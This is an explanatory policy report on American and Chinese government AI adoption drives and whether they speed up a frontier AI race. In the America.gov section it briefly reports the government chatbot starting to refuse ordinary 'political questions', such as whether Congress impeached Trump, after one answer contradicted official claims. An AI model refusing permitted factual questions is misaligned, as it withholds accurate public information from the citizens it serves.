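# Government AI adoption drives and the international AI race

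## What adoption drives are, and how they could speed up a race

An adoption drive is a state program that tries to increase the use of artificial intelligence quickly, through targets, mandates, subsidies, government purchases or the removal of rules. The two largest are America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, and China's "AI+" initiative, for which the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued detailed guidance that August. Both governments want factories, hospitals and public offices to use AI sooner than they otherwise would, and both have at times described their efforts as part of a contest with other nations. People who worry about advanced AI ask whether such programs also speed up the development of more powerful systems, where developers who fear being overtaken have a reason to skimp on testing.

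### Using AI and building it

Adoption is the use of AI by firms, agencies, armed forces or people. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through an economy over time. Many Chinese hospitals, for example, use AI to analyze CT scans and draft reports for doctors to review, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Futuristic buzzwords illustrate China's vision for people's well-being* (2025). A hospital that buys such a tool adopts AI. It runs a finished model, a process engineers call inference, and the purchase by itself does not make any model more capable.

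A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Frontier scaling, unlike adoption, means building more capable ones with more data, research and compute (the chips and data centers on which AI runs). To train a new model, a laboratory runs enormous amounts of data through thousands of chips, hoping to produce a system that can do what no earlier one could. States or developers are in a capability race when they hurry frontier scaling for fear that a rival will build more capable models first.

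Sellers of AI make much the same distinction. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, described the job of OpenAI, where she is chief financial officer, as closing the gap between where AI is advancing and how people, companies and countries use it. Sometimes developing frontier AI and adopting AI have little to do with each other. A program that analyzes CT scans may come from a medical imaging firm that has never trained a frontier model, and a laboratory may finish a frontier model months before any customer tries it.

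### With the drive and without it

A race accelerant is anything that makes the race faster or less careful than it would otherwise be. To tell whether an adoption drive is one, we need to compare frontier scaling with and without the drive. Frontier scaling would continue even if every adoption program ended tomorrow, so it proves little that laboratories build faster in a year when governments also promote AI.

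An adoption drive can affect a developer's speed and its care differently. It might lead the developer to cut a month of testing without changing the release date of its next model. It might also bring in more money, which could speed up development, and stricter customers, who could make the developer more careful.

The comparison is harder because the programs contain more than adoption measures. The White House website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* divides the plan into three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. A new data center can serve hospitals or train a frontier model. If the plan as a whole sped up frontier scaling, that might be due entirely to the permits for data centers and not to the push for adoption.

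### Three links from adoption to the race

Adoption drives could speed up a race most directly by bringing frontier developers more revenue, which they spend on compute. Friar says that "adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." By her figures, OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), she added that customers provide feedback and a view of future demand, which help the company decide what to research and where to add capacity. A hospital subsidy spent on a subscription to a frontier model would help pay for the developer's next round of compute.

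Friar is the finance chief of OpenAI, which needs investors, and her figures don't show whether revenue drove the growth in compute or compute drove the growth in revenue. She herself argues that more compute would have brought in customers faster. The figures also don't isolate the effect of governments. OpenAI claims more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses, and a government program matters here only if it adds customers or spending that would not have come anyway.

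Adoption can also slow frontier scaling, because chips used to serve customers are not available for training models. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, described this problem at a Beijing summit on January 10, 2026 (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). He said that OpenAI devotes a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, whereas at Chinese laboratories "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources" (Business Today, *Stretched thin*, 2026). Lin was speaking about access to computing power, which American export restrictions on advanced chips have reduced for Chinese firms.

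Whether adoption speeds up a developer's research therefore depends largely on whether the developer can turn revenue into more chips. If it can, today's customers help pay for the next training run. If export controls or shortages prevent it, each new hospital that uses its models leaves slightly less computing power for research, at least until supply catches up. Friar says OpenAI trains frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure, so the two uses compete less directly for the same machines.

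Adoption drives could also speed up a race through rivalry between governments. One state may see another's drive as a bid for power and respond by hurrying its own developers. China's 2017 AI development plan contains some of this reasoning. In it, the State Council wrote that developed countries were issuing AI plans to strengthen their competitiveness and security, and that China had to seize the initiative too (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). But this doesn't show that adoption drives provoke such a response. The State Council was referring to foreign plans for core technology, talent and standards, not to adoption such as hospitals buying software, and officials may cite a rival to justify what they already want to do.

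A rival might also respond by subsidizing its own hospitals, which would not be frontier scaling. It might even find the adoption drive reassuring. When delegates to China's annual political meetings discussed AI+ in March 2024, most understood it as a way to raise industrial productivity and thought China's advantage lay in applications rather than foundational research. Only a handful mentioned research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, according to ChinaTalk's *Two Sessions on AI*. An American official who read those proposals would have found little sign that China was rushing to build frontier AI, though actual officials may have read them differently.

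Urgency may also loosen safety conditions, because a government in a hurry has reasons to shorten tests, reviews and approvals. In March 2024, Chinese Premier Li Qiang asked for "prudent, accommodative supervision" and room for trial and error with new technologies, though he also insisted on a bottom line of security, the South China Morning Post reported. The American plan recommends a "try-first" culture for healthcare, a sector its drafters call "especially slow to adopt" AI, according to *White House unveils AI strategy with healthcare focus* in Becker's Hospital Review.

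Loosening the conditions on how AI is used does not by itself speed up the training of new models. If a hospital adopts a badly tested triage program, patients may come to harm, but no laboratory trains its next model sooner as a result. Looser conditions would affect frontier development only if they also changed how developers behave. For instance, a developer that no longer needs test results to win public contracts might release its models earlier and with less checking, and its competitors might then feel obliged to do the same.

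But users can also push developers to make AI more reliable, since users bear the cost of its mistakes. Friar wrote in July 2026 that customers should count the full cost of a successful outcome, including retries, human oversight and errors. This fits the American plan's explanation for slow adoption in healthcare, which Becker's Hospital Review summarizes as mistrust of automation, unclear governance and complicated regulation. If that explanation is right, clear safety rules might raise adoption. But reliability is only part of safety, since a model that never misreads a scan could still help a criminal break into the hospital's network.

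### The drive and its framing

An adoption drive is what the state buys, funds or requires. The frame is how its leaders explain the drive, in this case by saying that the nation is in a contest it has to win. People often conflate the two, but a government can choose them separately. For example, a health ministry could pay for CT software because radiologists are scarce, without mentioning any other country.

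American officials closely link AI adoption to the international race. The White House says on its AI website that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quotes a sentence from the plan saying that the country must both outdo its competitors in developing and distributing AI and dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers.

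China's adoption drive is easier to separate from the race on paper. The State Council's August 2025 guidance, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), opens with aims for spreading AI through the economy and society by 2027, 2030 and 2035. Its opening requirements name no rival country, and its six key fields include global cooperation. But Chinese leaders have used competitive language elsewhere. In the same month of 2024 that he announced AI+, Li Qiang told officials and business representatives that China "must strive to overtake rivals at the bend". A foreign government deciding how to respond will consider both the speech and the guidance.

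The distinction matters because the three links depend on the frame to different degrees. Money reaches a frontier developer whether the buyer talks about national victory or shorter waiting lists. A rival's alarm depends far more on the language, as does some of the urgency that weakens safety conditions, although an election or a budget deadline can also create urgency. A government that kept its subsidies but dropped the language of dominance might therefore calm a rival while sending just as much money to frontier developers, though a rival that distrusted the new language would still judge by the spending. The government might also find the subsidies harder to get through a legislature, since rivalry is one of the arguments that wins votes for them.

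### Before July 2025

China had already run a drive of this kind for the internet. Premier Li Keqiang presented "Internet Plus" in his annual policy statement, the government work report, on March 5, 2015 (State Council, 2015). The State Council issued detailed guidance in July 2015, with 11 key actions (USITO, *State Council Provides Guidance on the "Internet Plus" Action Plan*). The actions covered fields from farming and energy to finance and transport, and already included artificial intelligence (summary in China Law & Practice, *State Council, Guiding Opinions for Actively Enhancing "Internet+" Actions*, 2015).

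In 2015, China's State Council identified problems with how firms used the internet. It wrote that traditional firms knew too little about it and lacked the skills to exploit it, while internet firms did not understand traditional industries. The Council assigned tasks to named ministries, called for pilot regions and more government purchasing of cloud services, and promised to relax limits on market access. Its goals for 2018 and 2025 were broad, such as making the internet a major means of providing public services by 2018. The full text, in DigiChina's *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the “Internet Plus” Plan* (2015), is mostly about growth and industrial upgrading, with some passages on global competitiveness and taking Chinese firms abroad. It is about the closest known example of a large adoption drive presented with little emphasis on an international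 race.

A three-year plan specifically for AI followed in May 2016, still under Internet Plus, as the title of CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2016) indicates. The State Council then completed its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 8, 2017, and released it on July 20. Competition between countries featured prominently this time. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to be the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. It aimed for the core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

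In the 2017 plan, the State Council also called for rapid application of AI and breakthroughs in basic theory, and it expected demonstration projects to improve the technology itself. The plan thus treated adoption as a way to advance the technology as well as spread it, an early official version of the feedback that Friar describes.

Most accounts date AI+ to Premier Li Qiang's work report of March 5, 2024, but officials were already using the phrase in January. On January 24, Zhuang Shuxin, spokesman for the commission that supervises China's state-owned enterprises, promised at a press conference to launch a special "AI+" action, according to Xie and Kou (2024), in *国资委频频点题人工智能 鼓励“国家队”带头加速布局AI产业*. Xinhua's *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024) announced the initiative on the day of the work report, and China Daily's *“人工智能+”行动 AI Plus initiative* (2025) confirms that the phrase first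 entered the work report that year. The March version covered both research and applications and aimed for an internationally competitive digital industry, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's summary. A year later, the premier's report continued the initiative and backed the wide application of large AI models, according to the Chinese State Council's *Chinese robots show skills* (2025).

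The United States framed AI as a matter of national leadership before it began pushing federal agencies to adopt it. The White House's list of AI orders starts with one on "American leadership" in February 2019, followed by one on federal agencies' use of AI in December 2020. On January 23, 2025, three days into his second term, President Trump signed the order that led to the Action Plan. The order (Federal Register, 2025) makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gives senior officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so.

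The order sets no adoption target and includes no subsidy or purchase. The closest it comes to addressing AI use is instructing the White House budget office to revise, within 60 days, two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Trump also told officials to review everything the government had done under President Biden's AI safety order of October 2023 and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy. The 180-day deadline fell on July 22. The administration revealed its plan that week, as Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) recounts, and on July 23 Trump spoke about AI at a Washington summit called "Winning the AI Race".

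## What the United States program does

America's AI Action Plan is a list of recommendations from the White House to federal agencies. Many of them name the agency that should act, but the plan provides no money of its own and has no target for how many firms or employees should use AI by a given year. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with two goals. Its drafters wanted America to have the most powerful AI systems in the world and also to lead the world in applying them. (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws and policies.)

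### Adoption in the plan

America's AI Action Plan says that AI is held back less by a shortage of good models than by "the limited and slow adoption of AI, particularly within large, established organizations." It calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry, with healthcare as its main example.

To encourage AI adoption, the drafters proposed regulatory sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence" around the country. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out a product while a regulator watches, often with some rules relaxed. Startups, researchers and established companies would quickly deploy and test AI tools there, and in return share their data and results openly. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would enable the trials. One hospital could then learn from another's trial whether a triage program misses strokes. The drafters did not specify which rules a sandbox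 could suspend, or who would pay if a trial harmed a patient.

America's AI Action Plan also calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to bring together companies, officials and academics in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. These groups would develop national standards for AI and measure how much it raises productivity at realistic tasks. The measurements could also limit adoption where AI doesn't help. For example, hospitals would have a good reason not to buy a popular tool if the groups found that it saved doctors no time.

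America's AI Action Plan recommended a mandate that agencies provide frontier language models, with training, to all employees whose work could benefit, "to the maximum extent practicable". Specifying frontier models steered government demand toward the few companies that make them, although a small, cheap model could often handle work such as summarizing letters.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, would run a shared procurement toolbox to simplify purchasing. Any agency could use it to choose among several models, adapt them to its own work and see what other agencies use AI for. An agency that can easily compare models can also switch suppliers with less effort, which may keep developers competing for its business.

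The Pentagon would make the most lasting change. It would evaluate its main workflows, the routine steps behind jobs such as paying contractors, and list the ones to automate first. Once AI performs a workflow successfully, the Pentagon "should strive to permanently transition" to the AI version as quickly as practicable. The program requires military AI to be secure and reliable, but it does not define success or explain how the Pentagon would go back if a model later failed. Going back gets harder with time because the people who knew the manual process retire or take other jobs. A permanent switch also gives the company that supplies the model steady demand beyond the trial.

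### Measuring adoption against rivals

Under one recommendation, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence would regularly update assessments of how far the national security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would then keep adapting their own adoption programs to the results. The recommendation calls these "AI net assessments", after the military term for a comparison of one's own strengths and weaknesses with a rival's.

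If analysts concluded that the Chinese army plans its supply deliveries with AI and the American army doesn't, the Pentagon would have a reason to automate supply planning, whether or not its own logistics officers wanted it. If Beijing made the same kind of comparison, each side's progress would prompt the other's, and both armed forces could adopt AI faster than either had planned.

The assessments could also give the Pentagon less reason to hurry, if analysts found that the United States was well ahead. A careful estimate is a better guide for officials than a rumor. The drafters did not require agencies to respond to every assessment by adopting more AI.

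Adoption is hard to compare across countries. The Pentagon can count how many of its own employees open a chatbot, but it can't easily do the same for a foreign army. Chatbot use may also be a poor measure, since an army that uses AI mainly in drones might have few chatbot users and still be far ahead in combat. Analysts who have to guess may overestimate a rival's adoption, because their superiors are likely to blame them more for missing a rival's lead than for exaggerating one. Their estimates would probably be secret, so outside experts could not correct them.

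The assessments cover adoption, not frontier scaling. In a separate item, the drafters asked intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. An official could therefore respond to Chinese adoption with more American adoption and treat a large Chinese training run as a different problem. But both items appear under the heading "Enable AI Adoption", and many of the same agencies would handle both.

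### Which provisions serve which goal

The plan's three pillars mix adoption with frontier scaling. The first, for example, includes worker training, chatbots for civil servants and research into new kinds of AI. The table below sorts the main provisions by their most direct effect.

| Direct effect | Provision | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Raises adoption | Training in AI skills | Agencies fund training, and employers can reimburse some of it tax-free |
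| Raises adoption | Standards for healthcare, energy and agriculture | Buyers can judge AI tools more easily |
| Raises adoption | Sandboxes and centers of excellence | Firms try out tools with regulators and share the results |
| Raises adoption | Comparative adoption assessments | Security agencies adjust their use of AI in light of what rivals do |
| Serves frontier scaling | Faster permits and federal land for data centers | Developers get more compute sooner |
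| Serves frontier scaling | Grid upgrades and new power sources | Larger data centers can run |
| Serves frontier scaling | Chip manufacturing | American factories supply more of the chips for AI |
| Serves frontier scaling | Research into new approaches to AI | Scientists may find ways to build more capable systems |
| Does both | Frontier language models for federal employees | Staff use AI, and frontier developers gain a large customer |
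| Does both | Shared procurement toolbox | Agencies buy models faster, including frontier models |
| Does both | Permanent automation of defense workflows | The Pentagon uses more AI and becomes a steady buyer |
| Does both | Full-stack exports | Foreign users adopt AI, and American developers and chipmakers earn more |

Some entries could be classified differently. Cheaper power would also lower the cost of serving hospitals, and a defense workflow may need only simple software that no frontier developer makes. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are even harder to classify. The drafters wanted more small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them, but a business that runs a free model on its own computers pays the developer nothing and so does little to fund the next training run. However, the drafters also wanted America to have the leading open models, which someone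 would have to train.

One defense provision could even slow frontier scaling. Its drafters wanted agreements with cloud companies that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing in a national emergency. During a war, military users could then displace commercial training runs on those companies' chips.

The plan also includes safety measures that fit none of the three groups. It recommends research into how AI systems work internally and tests of frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It justifies the research partly by its value for adoption, since armed forces can't easily rely on a system in life-and-death situations if nobody can predict its behavior.

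### What the government has bought

The administration has been most visible in providing AI to its own employees. Through OneGov, GSA offers agencies AI services at almost no cost, and USAi gives them access to a variety of models at once, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. USAi closely resembles the toolbox in the plan. At these prices, developers earn little from civilian agencies at first, though they may hope for more lucrative contracts once employees depend on their products.

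The Pentagon has published the clearest user numbers. In December 2025 it introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its employees access to commercial AI tools, starting with Google's Gemini. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the department had only 80,000 AI users that month and that 1.5 million personnel were using the platform by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). The platform had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026), and in September a senior official reported more than two million in a single week (Graham, 2026).

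The Pentagon has about three million military and civilian workers, so two million users is roughly two-thirds of them. That is a large share after nine months, but the count doesn't measure how much people used the platform or whether they worked better. The earlier counts are vaguer. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the June figure as daily users, while DefenseScoop did not mention a period. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, published in February 2026, described the platform as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", which is the size of the workforce and far above the Pentagon's later counts.

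OpenAI's announcement also shows that the Pentagon took time to add suppliers. In June, ChatGPT and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, were still due to be added. On September 1, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was expanding the platform beyond Gemini to include both. At least three frontier developers could now reach one of the world's largest workforces through a single platform.

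Pentagon employees have also used GenAI.mil to build agents, programs that carry out a series of steps for a user. In April, an official said employees had built 100,000 agents within about two weeks (DefenseScoop, 2026). He linked the push to the department's loss of "some really, really good people" through a resignation program, and said that pressure on staff numbers would continue. This explanation does not involve China. Without these people, the department would also find it harder to return to manual work after automating a process.

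Yet Pentagon officials also invoke the AI race. Graham reported that the department's top AI officer, speaking around the time of the two-million figure, rejected calls to slow AI development and said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Those calls were about developing AI, not the Pentagon's use of it.

### Exports, science and the June memorandum

On July 23, 2025, the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order to promote AI exports. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the order created the American AI Exports Program, under which the Secretary of Commerce evaluates proposals from industry and the government offers financing. The plan describes the product as a "full-stack" package of chips, models, software, applications and standards. Groups of companies would assemble the packages, and buyers would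 have to meet American security requirements.

The drafters feared that countries unable to buy American AI would turn to rivals and come to depend on them. Exports therefore help the United States compete with those rivals, even when the buyer only wants an AI service for its tax office. They also bring revenue to American developers and chipmakers. But while chips are scarce, exporting them could slow American training runs by leaving fewer for American laboratories.

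In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which takes up the plan's proposals on science. He told the Energy Department to combine national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for AI experiments, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The platform is to be "closed-loop", which usually means the results of one experiment help choose the next. The mission's stated purpose is to speed up scientific discovery, so it is an adoption program for scientists, though such supercomputers could also train models.

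In June 2026, Trump issued an order on frontier AI and a memorandum pushing national security agencies to move faster on AI. In the order, he credited his administration with "accelerating responsible AI adoption across government and industry" and set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before their release (White House, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). In the memorandum, he called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centers that run them, from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

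The memorandum ties the adoption drive more closely to the frontier developers. An intelligence agency that works closely with a developer, instead of only buying a finished product, may learn earlier what new models can do and may ask for features it needs. The company gets a customer that is unlikely to leave, and the agency gains a stake in the company's success. Helping developers guard their models makes it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing one, which could reduce the pressure on American developers to hurry.

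### America.gov

On September 29, 2026, Trump extended the drive from federal employees to the public by launching America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about government services. He also signed an order making it the single online entry point for many of those services. The site draws on about 29,000 government websites, FedScoop reported. The chatbot uses frontier developers' models. Google confirmed that it runs partly on Gemini, and the government's chief design officer said that it also uses Grok, according to Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*.

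So far the chatbot only provides information and directions. Officials plan to let people apply for passports or enroll in Medicare through it in 2027. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing and the services of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. People can still use offices, telephones and the agencies' own websites. The White House budget office has 90 days, until December 28, to issue instructions for carrying out the order.

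The order requires AI on the site to be "accurate, reliable, and transparent". Soon after the launch, the chatbot answered that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election, which contradicted Trump's claims. Later that day it began refusing "political questions", including whether Congress had impeached Trump, according to Business Today's *Trump launches redesigned America.gov with AI chatbot*. It isn't clear who made the change or why, but officials may be tempted to make answers less useful when the government is the main source of answers about itself.

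### The term "Super Intelligence"

In a second order on September 29, Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. He had introduced the idea a week earlier at the United Nations General Assembly, where he said "artificial" made the technology sound fake. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that in the same speech he described a race with China that the United States had to win.

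The order uses "Super Intelligence" much more broadly than AI researchers, who normally use the term for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in every intellectual field. For now it covers everything that American law already calls artificial intelligence, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. This includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for human-defined goals, such as a program that flags a suspicious CT scan.

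This makes it harder to tell adoption from frontier scaling in official documents. If a federal agency announces a plan to spread Super Intelligence through rural clinics, a foreign official who reads only the headline may think it is a bid for the most powerful systems. China's government surely has careful analysts who would check the definition, but they would have to work out from the details of each American announcement what they could once have learned from the title.

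The order also started work on a legal definition. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, had 60 days, until November 28, to send Trump proposed legislation. He had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that only Congress can change the law and that the order does not say whether the proposal will become public. No draft seems to have appeared yet.

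A new definition could have practical effects beyond the name. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* mentions possible changes to laws that authorize AI research and NIST's work on standards. If Congress chose a narrow definition that fit only the most advanced systems, some programs for ordinary AI tools might lose their legal basis. Keeping the old definition and adding a separate one for advanced systems could instead help lawmakers treat frontier models differently from hospital software.

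### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, 2026, a few days after six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. He told the task force to coordinate the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect Americans' interests. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three others, including Michael, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. The task force has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play, so its report is due around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

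The group's work concerns frontier developers more than adoption. Under its reported charter, it is to consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group's report is also to cover standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including biosecurity and the control of models, according to the conservative site RedState (*Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026).

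Some of its leaders also have a stake in adoption. Michael reported the growth of GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon's AI office belongs to his part of the department. Another leader, Scott Kupor, runs the federal government's personnel office. Such officials know from experience how the tools work, but they may be reluctant to recommend limits that would slow their own programs.

Clayton and Kupor have argued for staying ahead. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", because being first would better equip the country to handle the dangers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Kupor warned that adversaries would keep advancing if America slowed down. He also said that developers must test their products before release and that the government should be able to verify their claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs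 Safety, US Competitiveness*.

The task force's powers are unclear. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority Clayton would have or whether he would review the most advanced models. The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5, partly to serve as its main contact with Clayton's group. The new task force's duties include coordinating AI prosecutions and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

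## What China's "AI+" program does

China's AI+ initiative has numerical targets for adoption, which the American plan lacks. In its August 2025 guidance, the State Council (2025) called for "new generation" smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also wants China to have fully entered a stage it calls the intelligent economy and smart society by 2035.

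### Fields and targets

The State Council's guidance covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It calls for scientists to use AI to speed up discoveries and farmers to use it for breeding, drones and machinery. It also calls for consumer products ranging from AI phones to companionship apps. The plans for livelihoods include virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis and support for elder care, while those for governance include running cities, warning of disasters and policing the internet. For global cooperation, the State Council promises open-source technology and help for poorer countries building their own AI.

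The State Council's "AI+" document mentions national security but includes no program for the armed forces, which presumably plan their use of AI elsewhere. The American plan has a set of recommendations for the Pentagon.

The 70 percent target is hard to check because the State Council did not define the penetration rate. It listed the devices it meant, including connected vehicles, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. But it did not say whether 70 percent refers to devices sold in a year, devices in use, or people who own one. These measures can differ widely. If people keep their phones for four years and AI phones go from none to 70 percent of sales this year, fewer than one in five phones in use at the end of the year would be AI phones.

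Agents are even harder to count, since one person may run several on a single phone. A manufacturer could also install an agent on every phone it sells, whether or not the owners ever open it. The government could then meet its target with little change in adoption.

The other goals for 2027 have no numbers. For example, the core industries of the intelligent economy should be "growing rapidly", and AI should play a much larger role in public governance. The goal for 2035 is even vaguer, so officials could declare almost any outcome a success.

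### Supporting measures

The State Council also wanted to improve what AI users and developers depend on, such as models, data and chips. The table sorts the main measures in the same way as the American ones.

| Direct effect | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Raises adoption | National pilot bases | Firms test AI for their industry with shared models, data and compute |
| Raises adoption | "Model as a Service" and "Agent as a Service" | Firms rent AI instead of building it |
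| Raises adoption | AI education for the general public | More people know how to use AI |
| Serves frontier scaling | Basic theory and new model designs | Researchers may find ways to build more capable models |
| Serves frontier scaling | AI chips and very large computing clusters | Developers can train larger models |
| Serves frontier scaling | Support for leading researchers | Laboratories can attract and keep scarce talent |
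| Does both | More efficient training and inference | Models cost less to build and to run |
| Does both | High-quality datasets | Developers train better models, and firms adapt them to their work |
| Does both | A national computing network | Users and developers can find spare compute |
| Does both | Open-source models and tools | Firms use models for free, and laboratories build on each other's work |
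| Does both | State investment and procurement | The state pays for AI products or for the companies that develop models |

The very large computing clusters are the clearest case of frontier scaling. A cluster connects thousands of chips to work on a single job, such as training a new model. A hospital does not need one to analyze CT scans, although the owner could divide a cluster among thousands of hospitals once training ends.

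Open source is a large part of the program. The State Council wanted universities to count open-source work toward students' credits and faculty evaluations. As in the United States, releasing models for free brings in little money to train the next ones, but other developers can study and improve on the released models. These developers may be foreign, so open models can also help China's rivals.

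The State Council called for more financial support, "patient capital" that investors can leave in a company for years, and full use of government procurement, but it named no sum. The effect of state money depends on what it funds. Patient capital could support a maker of farm robots or a laboratory that expects to lose money on frontier models for a decade.

The guidance does not mention artificial general intelligence. Its section on models asks for better performance on complex tasks, more efficient training and better tests of what models can do, but it sets no level of ability for them to reach. The American plan, by contrast, lists having the world's most powerful AI systems as one of its two main goals.

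The omission of AGI reflects what the State Council asked ministries and provinces to deliver, which was widespread use of AI and stronger technology to support it. It is weaker evidence of the government's overall intentions, because leaders could pursue AGI through other programs. It also reveals little about Chinese laboratories, which can work on AGI without the State Council naming it as a goal. A computing cluster built under AI+ would be just as useful for AGI research.

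### From Beijing to the factory

In its guidance, the State Council told every province and ministry to adapt the program to their own conditions. It put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, in charge of coordination. Ministries then wrote plans for their sectors.

The NDRC and National Energy Administration issued the energy plan, *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), two weeks later. It cites the State Council's guidance and is addressed to provincial energy offices and centrally owned companies. By 2027, the plan calls for at least five specialized large models in wide use across power grids, power generation, coal, and oil and gas, along with ten demonstration projects and 100 technical standards. It aims for China's energy AI to be among the best in the world by 2030.

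Most of the energy plan is about practical uses. Grid operators would forecast wind and solar output from weather data, power stations would detect failing equipment before it breaks, and dam operators would find defects earlier. Few of these tasks need a frontier model. But officials also wanted to coordinate electricity supply with computing, which could help anyone who runs a large data center.

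Eight agencies issued the plan for manufacturing in January 2026, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets these targets for 2027:

- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical application scenarios
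- 1,000 model companies for others to learn from

A scenario is a particular task in a particular setting, such as inspecting car parts for cracks. Officials can count 500 scenarios more easily than they can measure whether AI has made factories more productive. If their superiors judge them by the total, they may be tempted to count small projects or old software with a new name.

The manufacturing plan combines adoption with frontier scaling more than the energy plan does. It calls for small factory models, which use little compute and leave more for research. But it also calls for advances in high-end training chips and for laboratories to explore "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will change. Its focus on three to five general models could steer demand toward a few large developers, much as the American mandate to buy frontier models for federal employees would.

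Local governments supply some of the money. The eight agencies encouraged them to give companies "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower the cost of developing and using AI. The effect depends on who receives the vouchers and what the vouchers cover. For example, a small factory could use one to buy a tool that checks its products, or a developer could use one to train a model.

Provinces also write their own plans. Chongqing's plan for 2026 to 2030 emphasizes robots and other AI with a physical body, along with agents for particular industries, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). A state research center compares provinces' results, and it ranked Anhui fifth in the country for the use of AI in key manufacturing scenarios and seventh for the share of larger manufacturers that use large models (Ma and Wang, 2026, *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*). Such rankings give provincial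 leaders a reason to push local factories to adopt AI, and perhaps to overstate their progress.

Beijing has more direct control over the companies it owns. The commission that supervises them has published about 100 example scenarios for using AI in 20 sectors, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation*. In one, the steelmaker China Baowu uses AI to control a furnace from mixing the ingredients to removing the slag, which reportedly earns it tens of millions of yuan a year. State-owned firms have also assembled more than 1,000 datasets and built over 100 specialized AI models.

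Some of these companies supply AI as well as use it. State telecom operators are building large computing clusters, and central state-owned firms have developed foundation models (general models that others can adapt) called Xingchen and Jiutai. An order to adopt AI can therefore lead a state-owned group to train its own models, even if a private laboratory already offers a better one.

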